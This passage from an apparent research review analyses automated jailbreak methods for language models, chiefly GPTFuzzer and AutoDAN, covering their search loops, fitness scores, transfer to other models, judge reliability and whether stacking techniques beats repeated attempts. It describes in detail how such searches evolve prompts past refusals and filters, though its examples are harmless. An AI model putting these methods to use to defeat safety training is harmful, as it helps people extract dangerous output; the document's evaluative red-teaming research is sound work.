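Even a much lower error rate could affect that experiment. If the judge wrongly accepted one refusal in 800, about 21 of the 46 questions would appear solved by mistake alone, as many as the program reported solving. Such a low rate can't explain why the five best seeds solved every question in an average of 22 queries. But the more attempts a success took, the more it needs a human check. Yu and colleagues acknowledge finding some misjudged responses, usually ones that people would also find hard to classify, but they don't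 say how many.

The 96.2% accuracy may also not hold for new templates and other target models, because RoBERTa was trained only on ChatGPT's responses to the original 77 templates. *Characterizing and Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs against Jailbreak Attacks* (2024) found that a trained RoBERTa judge, possibly a different one, matched human labels on 80% of a separate set of 100 responses. Other kinds of judge have similar problems. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four judges on 596 human-labelled responses. One specially trained model identified 97% of the real successes, but about one in six of the responses it labelled as successes was a failure. Three general chat models identified between 6% and 65% of the real successes. The same attack could therefore look strong or weak depending on the judge.

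### Whether the templates transferred

To avoid templates that worked on only one model, Yu and colleagues ran a separate search on ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Vicuna together. A new template joined the pool only if it worked on at least one question with each model. Testing each template now took 300 queries, so the 80,000-query limit allowed about 267 templates.

*GPTFuzzer* then tested the five best templates on 100 new questions and nine more models. In 2023, these templates had a top-5 attack success rate above 60% on all of the commercial models tested, and about 80% on the largest version of Llama 2. The search had not used these questions or models, so these results are better evidence that the templates are useful than the scores from the search. The templates may not keep working on later models, though. When *TurboFuzzLLM* (2025) reran GPTFuzzer for comparison, GPTFuzzer did much worse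 on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Yu and colleagues also compared GPTFuzzer with Masterkey, an earlier method in which ChatGPT rewrites a successful human-written template. The rewritten templates did about as well as the human-written ones and much worse than GPTFuzzer's. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of feedback and variety in the rewriting. That may be right, but their version of Masterkey produced only five new templates, so GPTFuzzer's much larger number of attempts could also explain some of its advantage.

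### What the program couldn't do

GPTFuzzer changes the template but not the question. Yu and colleagues point out that a filter looking for forbidden words in the question could therefore block the whole prompt. The search also needs many queries, and a company that notices thousands of similar prompts from one account may cut off that account.

Low novelty is the program's most important limit for a comparison with human users. Yu and colleagues found that the new templates often shared expressions and structures, and that new patterns of attack were hard to discover. They attribute this to the program's dependence on human-written seeds. The operators probably contribute too. "Shorten" and "rephrase" are supposed to preserve the meaning, "expand" leaves the original text in place, and crossover combines material from two existing templates. Only "generate" is meant to produce different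 content, and even then in a similar style. As one remedy, Yu and colleagues suggest having a language model write the starting templates.

The rule for entering the pool may also hold back new ideas. GPTFuzzer discards any new template that fails on every question, so it can't build on an idea whose first version never works, though a person might keep working on that idea through several complete failures. The rule does allow some setbacks. A template needs only one success in 100, so the program can accept one that is worse than its parent. This lets it leave a local optimum that would trap a search accepting only improvements.

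## How did AutoDAN apply a genetic algorithm to jailbreak prompts?

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used a standard genetic algorithm, with a population, selection, crossover and mutation. (This is not the Liu whose team classified the 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat.) It scores prompts more finely than GPTFuzzer by using the probability that the model gives to each possible next word, which users of a chat website never see. The name refers to the automatic generation of prompts like DAN. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also used the name *AutoDAN*, but for a different method that writes a prompt one word at a time and has no population or crossover.

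### How the search runs

AutoDAN starts from one human-written prompt of the DAN type, where GPTFuzzer started from 77 templates. GPT-4 rewrites this prompt many times without changing its length, and the rewritten versions form the first population. Liu and colleagues wanted them to stay close to a prompt that had already worked somewhere, but to differ enough that the search wouldn't converge too early. The program then repeats these steps:

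1. Score every prompt in the population.
2. Replace some words with near-synonyms from prompts that scored well.
3. Score the prompts again and copy the top 10% unchanged into the next generation.
4. Choose parents for the remaining places, favouring prompts with high scores.
5. Give each pair of parents a 50% chance of exchanging sentences.
6. Give each resulting prompt a 1% chance of another rewrite by GPT-4.
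7. Stop if the target's response contains no common refusal phrase, or after 100 rounds.

Steps 1 and 2 run five times for each pass through steps 3 to 6. Copying the best prompts unchanged, which computer scientists call elitism, keeps selection and crossover from losing them. Each search handles a single request, so a test on 520 requests takes 520 searches and can produce 520 different prompts.

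### Why the score needs the model's probabilities

The fitness of a prompt is the log-likelihood of an agreeing opening. Liu and colleagues choose in advance how a cooperative reply would begin, such as "Of course, here is how to store onions", and measure how likely the model is to begin that way. A model writes a reply piece by piece, so the probability of the whole opening is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

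fitness = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ,

where p₁ is the probability of the first piece, p₂ is the probability of the second piece after the first, and so on. If an opening has four pieces with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, its overall probability is 0.36 and its fitness is about −1.0. The highest possible fitness is 0, for an opening that is certain.

This score gives a prompt partial credit for bringing the model closer to agreeing, even if the model still refuses. Suppose the model refuses two prompts in identical words, but the agreeing opening had a probability of one in a thousand after the first and one in a million after the second. Their fitness scores are −6.9 and −13.8, so the program can keep the first. AFL's progress on JPEG images depended on the same kind of partial credit.

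An ordinary user can't calculate this score, because a chat website shows only the model's output, not the probabilities of the words it could have produced. Liu and colleagues therefore ran the search on three open models, Vicuna-7B, Guanaco-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Dong and colleagues see an advantage in needing only a fitness value, but an outsider can't benefit from this, because calculating the value requires access to the model.

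An agreeing opening is also an imperfect proxy for a successful jailbreak. A model can agree and then go off topic or decline, and it can answer in full after an opening that the score doesn't count. Selection favours prompts that make one particular opening likely, whatever follows it. The check for refusal phrases in step 7 catches some of the failures, but it runs only after selection.

### How it chooses parents

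Prompts outside the top 10% compete to become parents through a softmax, a formula that turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For a prompt with fitness Sᵢ,

chance of selection = e^Sᵢ / (sum of e^Sⱼ over all the competing prompts).

Take three competing prompts with fitness scores of −1.0, −1.5 and −2.0.

| Fitness | e^fitness | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.368 | 0.368 / 0.726 = 0.51 |
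| −1.5 | 0.223 | 0.223 / 0.726 = 0.31 |
| −2.0 | 0.135 | 0.135 / 0.726 = 0.19 |

The weakest prompt still has almost one chance in five of being selected, which helps preserve variety. Raising e to the power of a logarithm undoes the logarithm, so 0.368 in the middle column is the probability of the agreeing opening. AutoDAN therefore selects parents in proportion to how likely each one makes that opening, much as the simulated novices on Jailbreak Chat chose prompts in proportion to the votes each had received.

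Only the differences between scores matter. Scores of −11.0, −11.5 and −12.0 would give the same three chances, so selection can work even when an agreeing reply is extremely unlikely. It stops working when the scores barely differ. Scores of −12.00, −12.01 and −12.02 give chances of 34%, 33% and 33%, so the choice is almost random. Something like this may explain a weakness that Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They found that the search did poorly on Llama 2 when it also had a strong system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), and they compared the problem to a learning algorithm receiving almost no signal about which way to move. Their main results come from Llama 2 without a system prompt.

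### What crossover and mutation change

Crossover cuts two parents between sentences, at up to five random places, and a coin toss for each section decides which child receives which parent's version. If the parents have sentences A1 to A4 and B1 to B4, and the cuts fall after the first and third sentences, the children might be

A1 B2 B3 A4 and B1 A2 A3 B4.

AutoDAN's crossover cuts prompts only between sentences, and the sections keep their positions. Every prompt in the population is a rewording of the same original, so B2 will usually mean much the same thing as A2, and the crossover mostly swaps different wordings of the same instruction. Because it recombines members of one lineage, it is unlikely to bring together two techniques that users invented separately, whereas GPTFuzzer's crossover can.

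In the mutation step, GPT-4 rewrites a prompt. At a rate of 1%, a line of descent lasting 100 generations would go through about one rewrite. Most of GPT-4's contribution probably comes from creating the initial population. Liu and colleagues tested that step on 100 requests, using the simpler version of the program, which has no word-replacement step. The attack success rate (ASR) on Llama 2 was 51% when GPT-4 wrote the initial population, and 33% when the program made it by giving each word a 10% chance of replacement with a random synonym.

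To find which words tend to appear in good prompts, the word-replacement step gives each word the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, leaving out very common words and proper nouns. Here is how it would score the words in three harmless templates.

| Template | Fitness |
|---|---|
| Answer as a retired ship's cook would | −1.0 |
| Answer as an elderly ship's cook would | −1.5 |
| Reply as a retired ship's cook would | −2.0 |

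"Answer" scores (−1.0 − 1.5) / 2 = −1.25 and "reply" scores −2.0, so "answer" is the better candidate to replace "reply" in other prompts. The program steadies the scores by averaging each one with the word's score from the previous round. If "answer" scored −1.75 last time, its new score is −1.5.

This method takes little computation, but it gives only a rough estimate of each word's contribution. "Retired" averages −1.5, the same as "elderly", although it appears in both the best template and the worst. Words can hitchhike here too, scoring well only because they appear alongside useful ones.

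### How well it worked

Liu and colleagues compared AutoDAN with the unaltered DAN prompt and with GCG, an automated attack from 2023, on the same 520 requests. GCG adds a string of characters to the request. It chooses them using gradients, which are calculations inside the model that estimate which changes would make it more likely to begin its response by agreeing. The tests used models released in 2023 and counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success.

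| Method | Vicuna-7B | Guanaco-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written DAN prompt | 34.2% | 36.2% | 2.3% |
| GCG | 97.1% | 98.1% | 45.4% |
| AutoDAN | 97.7% | 98.5% | 60.8% |

The two automated methods had clearly different results only on Llama 2. The comparison with human writing favors AutoDAN, because one DAN prompt got one attempt at each request while AutoDAN could search for up to 100 rounds. One prompt is also a poor sample of what users had written. In Yu and colleagues' test, the best of 77 human-written templates worked on 20% of the questions with Llama 2, though the questions and judge were different. AutoDAN's 60.8% on Llama 2 isn't directly comparable with GPTFuzzer's 60% either, because GPTFuzzer's figure is for a single template used on every question, while AutoDAN ran a separate search for each request.

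The ASR may also be unreliable, since the search stops when it finds no refusal phrase and the ASR then counts responses with no refusal phrase. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 check whether each response answered the request, which gave success rates of 65.6% on Llama 2 and 91.7% on Vicuna. They also compared the phrase list and GPT-4 with the majority opinion of five people on 50 of Llama 2's responses to GCG. The people and the phrase list each counted seven successes but disagreed on 12 of the 50 responses, so they can have had only one success in common. GPT-4 counted 12 successes, which must have included all seven that the people counted, plus five mistakes. If GPT-4 made mistakes at the same rate on AutoDAN's responses, the true figure for Llama 2 would be about 61%, although a correction based on five mistakes is very rough.

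AutoDAN's clearest advantage over GCG is that its prompts read like normal writing. GCG's additions are usually gibberish, and a filter can detect them by their perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = e^(−average log-probability of each piece of the text).

On Llama 2, GCG's prompts had an average perplexity of 1,028, compared with 54 for AutoDAN's and 23 for the original DAN prompt. A filter that blocked messages above a set perplexity reduced GCG's attack success rate from 45.4% to zero and left AutoDAN's unchanged. In another test, GPT-3.5 paraphrased each prompt before Vicuna received it. Across 100 requests, GCG's success rate fell from 97% to 6%, and AutoDAN's fell from 97% to 68%. Most of AutoDAN's prompts therefore worked because of their meaning rather than their exact wording.

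### How well the prompts transferred

AutoDAN prompts developed on Vicuna succeeded on only 6.4% of requests to Llama 2, a few points above GCG's 2.7% and the 2.3% for the DAN prompt with no search. Prompts developed on Llama 2 transferred much better, succeeding on 72.9% of requests to Vicuna.

The early stop may explain part of this. The original prompt already worked on a third of requests to Vicuna, so many searches there probably ended after a few small changes. Searches on Llama 2 had to run longer, so their final prompts had gone through more selection. Liu and colleagues suspect that AutoDAN transferred better than GCG because gradients fit a prompt closely to one model's quirks, while meaningful sentences exploit flaws that models share.

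The prompts AutoDAN developed on Llama 2 succeeded on 65.8% of requests to the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, but on only four of 520 requests to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The prompts were also partly specific to the requests they were developed for. When Liu and colleagues tried each prompt on the next 20 requests in the list, the ASR on Llama 2 fell from 60.8% to 28.1%.

### Which parts of the program mattered

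Liu and colleagues built the program one part at a time and tested each version on Llama 2. Each row of this table includes the parts from the rows above it.

| Version | ASR | Requests out of 520 | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written DAN prompt, no search | 2.3% | 12 | none |
| Basic search from a substitute prompt | 27.3% | 142 | 838 seconds |
| The same search from the DAN prompt | 41.5% | 216 | 767 seconds |
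| With rewriting by GPT-4 in place of random synonyms | 56.2% | 292 | 723 seconds |
| With word scores as well (the two-level search) | 60.8% | 316 | 715 seconds |

Starting from the DAN prompt added 14 percentage points, even though the prompt rarely worked on Llama 2 on its own. GPTFuzzer's search from failed templates had a similar result, so a human-written prompt can be a useful starting point even after it stops working as a jailbreak. Better starting points also made the search faster, because it stops at the first success.

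The search that scored 27.3% still had human help, because Liu and colleagues wrote the substitute prompt it started from. That prompt was about as long as the DAN prompt and told the model to act as an assistant that answers everything, which is already much of the idea behind DAN. The 14-point difference therefore measures how much better one user's prompt was than a plainer version of a similar idea. A search that started from unrelated text might have done much worse.

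Rewriting by GPT-4 raised the success rate about as much as the DAN prompt did. Word scores made the attack work on only 24 more requests, a gain of 4.6 percentage points. That could be chance, since the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points if the two results were independent. On Vicuna and Guanaco, the two-level search scored slightly lower than the simpler one by GPT-4's check.

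All of these searches used crossover, so the experiment can't show how much crossover contributed. The order of the additions also matters, since GPT-4's rewriting might have added more or less to a search that started from the substitute prompt.

### What both programs took from users

GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN took their texts from users and their loops from computing.

| | GPTFuzzer | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|
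| Texts from users | 77 templates from Jailbreak Chat | One prompt of the DAN type |
| Loop from computing | Software fuzzing and tree search | Genetic algorithm |
| Source of partial credit | Share of many questions that succeed | Probability of an agreeing opening |
| What crossover mixes | Any two templates, blended by ChatGPT | Sentences from two versions of one prompt |

Neither paper based its loop on a study of how communities remix prompts. Liu and colleagues knew of the research that collected and classified users' jailbreaks, and they present AutoDAN as a bridge between the online community's discoveries, by which they mean the prompts themselves, and algorithm design. They describe handcrafted jailbreaks as the work of individual users, which is hard to scale and slow to adapt when models change. They chose a genetic algorithm because gradients give little useful guidance about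 which meaningful word to change.

That the programs resemble the communities is therefore weak evidence about how the communities worked. The programs do show that a loop can improve a human-written prompt even if it encodes little about how refusals work. But both programs started with prompts that already reflected whatever insight and selection had gone into them, including the idea of an AI character without rules.

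### Can a search do without human examples?

Some later programs start with no human-written jailbreak. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), by the same lead author, describes one that replaces the population of prompts with a library of strategies, which is empty at the start. One language model, the attacker, writes a prompt with no restriction on strategy. The target responds, and another model scores the response. After many attempts, the program compares pairs of prompts. When one scored higher, a further model describes what changed and stores the description as a strategy.

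When the target later gives a response similar to one in its records, the program looks up the strategies that raised the score most from that point and passes them to the attacker. If it finds only strategies that did badly, it instructs the attacker to avoid them and devise a new one. The attacker can therefore use the target's responses, which GPTFuzzer's mutation step doesn't receive, and the program doesn't need the target's probabilities. Its ASR on a GPT-4 model from November 2023 was 88.5%, which rose to 93.4% with seven human-designed strategies from academic papers added. *AutoDAN-Reasoning* (2025) extends the method, using DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, as both the attacker and the scorer.

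Even with an empty library, though, the attacker can draw on its training data. Language models are trained on enormous amounts of web text, and people had been posting and discussing jailbreaks online since December 2022. An attacker trained on those discussions could reproduce role-play from them, and the library would record it as a discovery. Even a model trained on older text would have learned about disguise, flattery, false authority and fiction, which people wrote about long before chatbots. Measuring how much this knowledge matters would require searching a model's training data for jailbreaks, or training an attacker without them and comparing the strategies it finds.

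Zhu and colleagues' method is a harder case because it doesn't instruct any model to write a jailbreak. It adds text to the request one word at a time, from left to right. For each position, it combines two scores: how much a word would raise the probability that the model's reply begins by agreeing, and how likely the word is to come next in ordinary text. The results often used strategies found in human jailbreaks, although the method started with no examples of them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why such jailbreaks work on different models.

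These strategies may exploit real weaknesses, so that any competent search will tend to find them. But the score that keeps the text readable comes from a language model, which learned from human writing. GCG also searches for prompts that make the model begin its reply by agreeing, but it has no such score. Its prompts are gibberish, and they still succeeded on 45.4% of requests to Llama 2. Since a jailbreak doesn't have to resemble anything a person would write, the human-like strategies may come at least partly from the requirement to sound human.

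### How the two programs did in other people's tests

*HarmBench* (2024) introduced a standard set of requests and procedures for testing attacks, because methods were hard to compare when each inventor had used different tests. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) used 240 of these requests to test human attackers and both programs against models with added defences.

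| Attack | RR defence | LAT defence | DERTA defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 0.4% | 0.0% | 29.6% |
| GPTFuzzer | 0.8% | 0.0% | 34.2% |
| Six automated attacks together | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% |
| Human attackers | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

On two of the defended models, the automated attacks succeeded on at most two requests. The people could send several messages in a conversation, so their lead doesn't prove that they search better than programs when both can send only one. On the third model, the best automated attack, GCG, succeeded on 35.0% of requests. All six together succeeded on about twice as many, so they must have succeeded on partly different requests.

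AutoDAN did worse in a more recent test. In *CRaFT*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran it against Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, on four sets of requests. Its success rate averaged 3.8%, compared with 6.7% for asking directly, and was lower on all four sets. Well-known jailbreaks also did worse than asking directly on GPT-3.5 after its November 2023 update. In both cases, the model may have treated DAN-like text as a warning sign. However, Kim and colleagues were testing AutoDAN as a comparison for their own method, and researchers usually have less reason to optimize a competing method.

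In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had language models rebuild 30 published attacks and ran them all on the same ten models. Neither AutoDAN nor GPTFuzzer is among the 30. They left for future work any attacks that need access to a model's internal calculations, which would exclude AutoDAN. GPTFuzzer needs only the model's responses, so it must be missing for some other reason.

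Fang and colleagues' work still helps with reading other people's re-tests, because it measures how much an attack's results depend on how it was rebuilt. The rebuilt attacks came within 5.7 percentage points of the published attack success rate (ASR) on average, but individual results ranged from 16 points below to 20 points above. For five attacks, they compared versions built from the paper alone with versions that also used the original code. The average ASR was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, so a low score in somebody else's comparison can come from missing details as well as from a weak attack.

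## Does combining techniques find more than small edits or repeated attempts?

AutoDAN's tests did not establish how much crossover helps. To measure the benefit of combining techniques, researchers have to compare it with easier alternatives, such as trying again or changing a few words.

### The 19% test

Suppose two techniques each succeed on 10% of attempts. Someone who tries one and then the other fails only if both fail. If the attempts are independent, that happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so at least one of them works 19% of the time. For any two techniques with success rates a and b,

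chance that at least one works = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

A single prompt that stacks both techniques should also score 19% if each technique keeps its 10% chance of working, independently of the other. A score above 19% is therefore evidence that the techniques achieve something together that they don't achieve separately. A score of 15% isn't evidence of that, although the stacked prompt would still be a better choice than either technique alone for someone with only one attempt. A score below 10% means the techniques interfere with each other.

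The success rate that a combination has to beat rises quickly as people add techniques. If five techniques each work 10% of the time, independently of one another, then trying them separately gives a 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, chance that at least one works. A five-part stack that succeeds 40% of the time therefore does slightly worse than separate attempts, even though it succeeds four times as often as any one of its parts.

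The formula assumes that the two tries succeed independently, but the true result depends on how much their successes overlap. Here are three possibilities for 100 requests.

| Where the two techniques succeed | Requests that at least one gets answered |
|---|---|
| On the same 10 requests | 10 |
| Independently of each other | 19 on average |
| Never on the same request | 20 |

It is safer to run both techniques on the same requests and count how many were answered by either. GPTFuzzer's seeds give some idea of how far real results depart from independence. When Yu and colleagues tested their 77 human-written templates on Llama 2, an average of 0.96 templates worked on each question, which is about 1.2% of attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance, about 38 of the 100 questions would have resisted all 77 templates. In fact 46 did, probably because some questions were harder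 than others. (Allowing for some templates being better than others would lower the expected number further.)

Repeating one prompt raises the same problem, because an attack success rate (ASR) of 10% doesn't show how much a second attempt would add. The technique might work 10% of the time on every request, in which case a second attempt brings the success rate to 19%. Or it might always work on one request in ten and never on the rest, in which case a second attempt adds nothing.

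A combination can also score highest by luck. Five techniques make ten pairs. If each pair has a true success rate of 19% and a researcher tests each on 20 requests, there is about an even chance that at least one pair will score 35% or more. A program that tests hundreds of combinations is even more likely to produce a high score by luck, so the winning combination needs another test on new requests.

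### Trying again, with or without small edits

A simple formula converts a stack's success rate into a number of repeated attempts. If a technique succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the number of attempts needed to match a stack with success rate s is

n = ln(1 − s) / ln(1 − p).

One attempt with a stack that succeeds 60% of the time is about as likely to work as at least one of nine attempts with a technique that succeeds 10% of the time. This saves useful effort for a person typing into a chat window but matters little for a program, since GPTFuzzer's several hundred queries per question cost only about five or six US cents. Programs can therefore rely on best-of-N sampling, which means making N randomly varied attempts and keeping any that works.

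Small edits can be enough when a prompt has only recently stopped working. Random typing errors made some of the prompts that OpenAI's November 2023 update had blocked work again, but novices who wrote jailbreaks from scratch had no success with minor changes to a plain request. This suggests that larger changes are needed when no similar prompt works, though a larger change could be a single new idea rather than a combination of techniques.

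### The building-block hypothesis

According to Holland's building-block hypothesis, crossover can join parts that are already good by themselves, which is a reason to expect more from combinations than from large changes in general. The mathematics of genetic algorithms had shown how good patterns spread through a population but not how new ones arise, and it had treated crossover only as something that breaks patterns up. In *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992) called the belief that crossover lets genetic algorithms beat simpler searches a "folk theorem" without firm support. To test it, they designed a problem that should have suited crossover perfectly.

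Each candidate was a string of 64 digits, each 0 or 1, divided into eight blocks of eight. A block earned 8 points if it was complete, meaning all eight digits were 1, and nothing otherwise. The blocks were grouped into four fixed pairs. A complete pair earned another 16 points, a complete half of the string another 32, and the complete string another 64, for a maximum of 256. A string with only its first two blocks complete scored 8 + 8 + 16 = 32. One with only its second and third blocks complete scored 16, because those two belonged to different pairs.

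Mitchell and colleagues' initial results favoured the hypothesis. Over 50 runs of each search, the genetic algorithm took an average of 590 generations to find the string of 64 ones with crossover and 1,022 without it. Hill climbing, which keeps one candidate and tries to improve it step by step, never found the string in the equivalent of 2,000 generations, and its best score was 38% of the maximum.

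Then they removed the extra points for pairs and halves. The search sped up, to 427 generations, although they had expected it to slow down. With the extra points, a string that completed a pair scored so much higher than the others that its copies took over the population, including their useless zeros. Strings with good blocks elsewhere died out, and the search had to find those blocks again. Something similar could happen in a community if everyone copies a popular jailbreak, including its useless parts, and stops sharing other prompts that contain a technique it lacks.

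Mitchell, Holland and Forrest followed this up in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, with results worse for the hypothesis. They used a simpler version in which only the eight blocks earned points, and tried more kinds of hill climbing. One kind changed a single random digit at a time and kept the change unless it lowered the score.

| Search | Average number of strings tested before finding the answer |
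|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm with crossover | 61,334 |
| Two hill climbers that moved only uphill | not found in 256,000 |
| Hill climber that also accepted neutral changes | 6,179 |
| Idealised genetic algorithm, by calculation | about 700 |

Accepting neutral changes makes the difference because most single changes leave the score alone. A search that waits for an improvement gets stuck almost at once, while one that accepts neutral changes can wander until it happens to complete a block. After that, it rejects any change that would break the block. Mitchell and colleagues calculated that a single block should take about 301 tests. Later blocks take longer, because more and more of the changes fall on finished blocks and are wasted. The expected total is

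301 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 6,550,

which is close to the 6,179 they observed.

The idealised algorithm in the last row shows how much recombination could gain. It tests a new random string each time and copies any block it hasn't found before into a saved string. This should take roughly 2⁸ × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or about 700 tests, one-ninth as many as the successful hill climber. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this version has an unfair advantage, because the blocks that matter are specified in advance.

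People who combine jailbreak techniques have some of that knowledge. A user who recognises the role-play in one prompt and the answer format in another can copy each one whole, though they may be wrong about which of them works. Recombination might therefore help people who stack techniques deliberately more than it helps a blind search.

### When recombination has an advantage

Mitchell and colleagues then made the problem larger and weakened selection so that copies of one good string couldn't fill the population so quickly. With 128 digits, the genetic algorithm reached complete groups of two and four blocks much faster than the hill climber, and found a group of four about twice as often over 37 runs. Neither search reached a complete group of eight within a million tests.

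Watson argues in *Analysis of recombinative algorithms on a non-separable building-block problem* that the original test was a poor showcase for crossover because each block contributed to the score separately, so a hill climber could finish the blocks one at a time. He studied a problem in which one block's value depends on the contents of another. The number of local optima in this problem grows exponentially with its size if the search uses only mutation. He proved that if the search uses recombination, some crossover always raises the score until it reaches the best solution.

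An everyday example is a message with every word spelled backwards and a note explaining how to read it. They make sense together, but someone who tested them separately would probably discard both, because the note is useless without the message and the backwards words are confusing.

Watson designed his problem to be as easy as possible for recombination and very hard for mutation, so it proves that such problems exist but doesn't show that they are common. Recombination may also fail if the whole population comes to share the same value at even one position.

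The 19% test can also indicate whether jailbreak techniques depend on each other. If they contribute separately, a stack should score about as well as separate tries with its parts, and a user could build it by adding one technique at a time. If some techniques work only in combination, the stack should score much higher than 19%, and a user who tests each technique alone may never find it, as the backwards message illustrates.

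### Replacing one parent with random material

When crossover beats small edits, the reason may be that it makes a larger change, rather than that it brings in good material from the second parent. In *Crossover, Macromutation, and Population-based Search*, Jones proposed a way to separate these two explanations. He calls a large random change a macromutation, and warns that crossover can appear useful when macromutation without a population would do as well or better.

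His thesis, *Evolutionary Algorithms, Fitness Landscapes and Search* (1995), calls this the "headless chicken" test. As *Evolving A-Type Artificial Neural Networks* (2011) explains, the program takes one parent from the population but replaces the other with a completely new individual. The child changes about as much as it would in ordinary crossover, but inherits nothing useful from a second parent. If the search does just as well, ordinary crossover was acting only as a large mutation.

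In the BREAD example, joining the first four letters of BREAT to the last letter of BREZD gives BREAD. If a random string replaces BREAT, the same cut gives BREAD only when that string begins with BREA, which has a 1 in 456,976 (26⁴) chance. The second parent clearly matters here. It also mattered in the 2011 study, where researchers evolved simple neural networks for two tasks and ordinary crossover beat the random-partner version on both.

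It isn't obvious what should count as a random partner for a jailbreak template. A string of random letters would make the prompt nonsense, so almost any real template would look better. A passage about gardening, as long as a template, would test whether extra text is enough. A new template written by a language model would test whether material that has survived selection is better than material the model can produce on demand. A full test would include both the gardening passage and the new template.

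### GPTFuzzer's comparison of operators

GPTFuzzer provides the most direct comparison between combining prompts and editing them. Yu and colleagues ran the program with one of its five operators at a time, using the same seeds, questions and query limit as in their main test on Llama 2. Top-1 ASR again refers to the best template, and top-5 ASR to the best five together.

| Operator | Top-1 ASR (2023) | Top-5 ASR (2023) |
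|---|---|---|
| Crossover | 47% | 72% |
| Expand | 39% | 65% |
| Generate | 37% | 55% |
| Rephrase | 32% | 59% |
| Shorten | 23% | 49% |
| All five | 60% | 87% |

Crossover did best of the five operators on both measures. "Rephrase" and "shorten" had the two lowest top-1 scores. They are the closest to small edits, because both are supposed to keep the template's meaning. Shortening barely improved on the best human-written template, which had scored 20%. Every operator had the same number of queries, so extra attempts can't explain crossover's lead.

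The 8-point lead over "expand" is less certain. Each figure seems to come from a single run, and in later tests the full program's top-1 ASR had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between runs. If the single-operator versions vary as much, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 4 points, so the lead could be partly luck. The gaps of 15 and 24 points over rephrasing and shortening are much harder to explain by luck.

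Yu and colleagues suggest that crossover did well because it generates new templates by combining two existing ones. That is plausible, but crossover also had many more distinct starting points than the operators that alter one template, since 77 seeds make 2,926 possible pairs. It may also have produced larger changes or longer prompts.

The comparison doesn't include a random-partner version, which would have helped to separate these explanations. The nearest substitute is "Generate", in which ChatGPT writes new content in the style of one template, so the change is large but uses no material from a second parent. "Generate" scored 10 points below crossover on top-1 ASR and 17 below on top-5. This is some evidence that the second parent matters, but "Generate" isn't a clean control, because ChatGPT received different instructions and one template instead of two.

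The experiment tested each operator alone, so it also doesn't show how much crossover adds to the other four. To measure that, Yu and colleagues would have had to run the full program without crossover. If the remaining four operators still reached about 60%, the program wouldn't need crossover, even though it works well alone.

All these results come from one 2023 model, Llama 2, where the operators had much more room for improvement than they would have had on ChatGPT. The test also compared ways of altering whole templates, and a crossover between two role-play prompts may only combine two versions of one technique. The 47% therefore isn't an estimate of what combining different techniques achieves.

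### Combining named techniques

Some researchers have combined techniques directly instead of relying on crossover. *H4RM3L* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) represents each attack as a series of text transformations. Each transformation takes in text and returns text, so a program can apply one to the output of the previous one.

This notation shows that the order of techniques matters. Suppose R spells every word backwards, and C adds an instruction to answer as a ship's cook. C(R(x)) spells only the question x backwards, while R(C(x)) also spells the instruction backwards. Five transformations can be applied in 120 orders, so one failed order doesn't prove that the techniques can't work together.

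Doumbouya and colleagues credit *Jailbroken*, the 2023 paper that proposed competing objectives and mismatched generalization, with showing that combining individual attacks could raise the success rate. This is early evidence in favour of stacking, but a combination can beat each individual attack and still do no better than trying all of them separately.

*RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that combinations of attack methods beat the stronger of their two parent methods by an average of 10.7 percentage points on its development set. That average doesn't show how many combinations beat trying both parents separately, because the gain needed depends on the parents' success rates. If each parent succeeds 10% of the time, two independent tries succeed 19% of the time, so a combination needs a 9-point gain to match them. If the parents succeed 50% and 40% of the time, two tries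 succeed 70% of the time, and the combination needs a 20-point gain. Some of the reported gain may also come from refinement, because the combinations were refined on the same requests used to score them.

### Whether the answers are still useful

A stack can make refusals less common and also make the answers worse. The model may spend its effort on the character, the code or the verse form, or misunderstand the question. The useful success rate is

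share of requests answered × share of those answers that are correct.

Suppose a single technique gets 20% of requests answered, and 90% of those answers are correct. Suppose a stack of techniques gets 40% answered, but only 40% of those answers are correct. A judge that checks only for refusals would score the stack twice as high, although the share of requests answered correctly falls from 18% to 16%.

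Earlier results suggest that this is a real risk. ChatGPT sometimes explained a program wrapped around a question instead of answering the question. *Jailbroken* allowed for such cases by sorting replies into refusals, harmful answers on the right topic, and everything else, including irrelevant replies. Doumbouya and colleagues adopted these categories and counted only the harmful, on-topic answers as successes. This excludes irrelevant replies, but the successes can still include on-topic answers that are wrong.

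Researchers can measure the loss of accuracy safely by asking harmless questions with known answers, such as sums, and comparing how often the model gets them right with and without the template. The difference is sometimes called a jailbreak tax. If every added technique reduces accuracy, the best stack for getting a reply may have more parts than the best stack for getting a correct one. The test is imperfect because a template might interfere more with a long explanation than with a sum.

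### The missing controls

The table lists the comparisons that would separate a real benefit of combining techniques from other explanations, and whether GPTFuzzer's operator test included them.

| Control | What it would rule out | In GPTFuzzer's operator test? |
|---|---|---|
| The same number of attempts with small edits | Success from trying more often | Yes |
| Each part alone, and the stack, on the same requests | One part doing all the work | No |
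| Separate attempts with each part, counting a success by any of them | A gain no larger than several tries would give | No |
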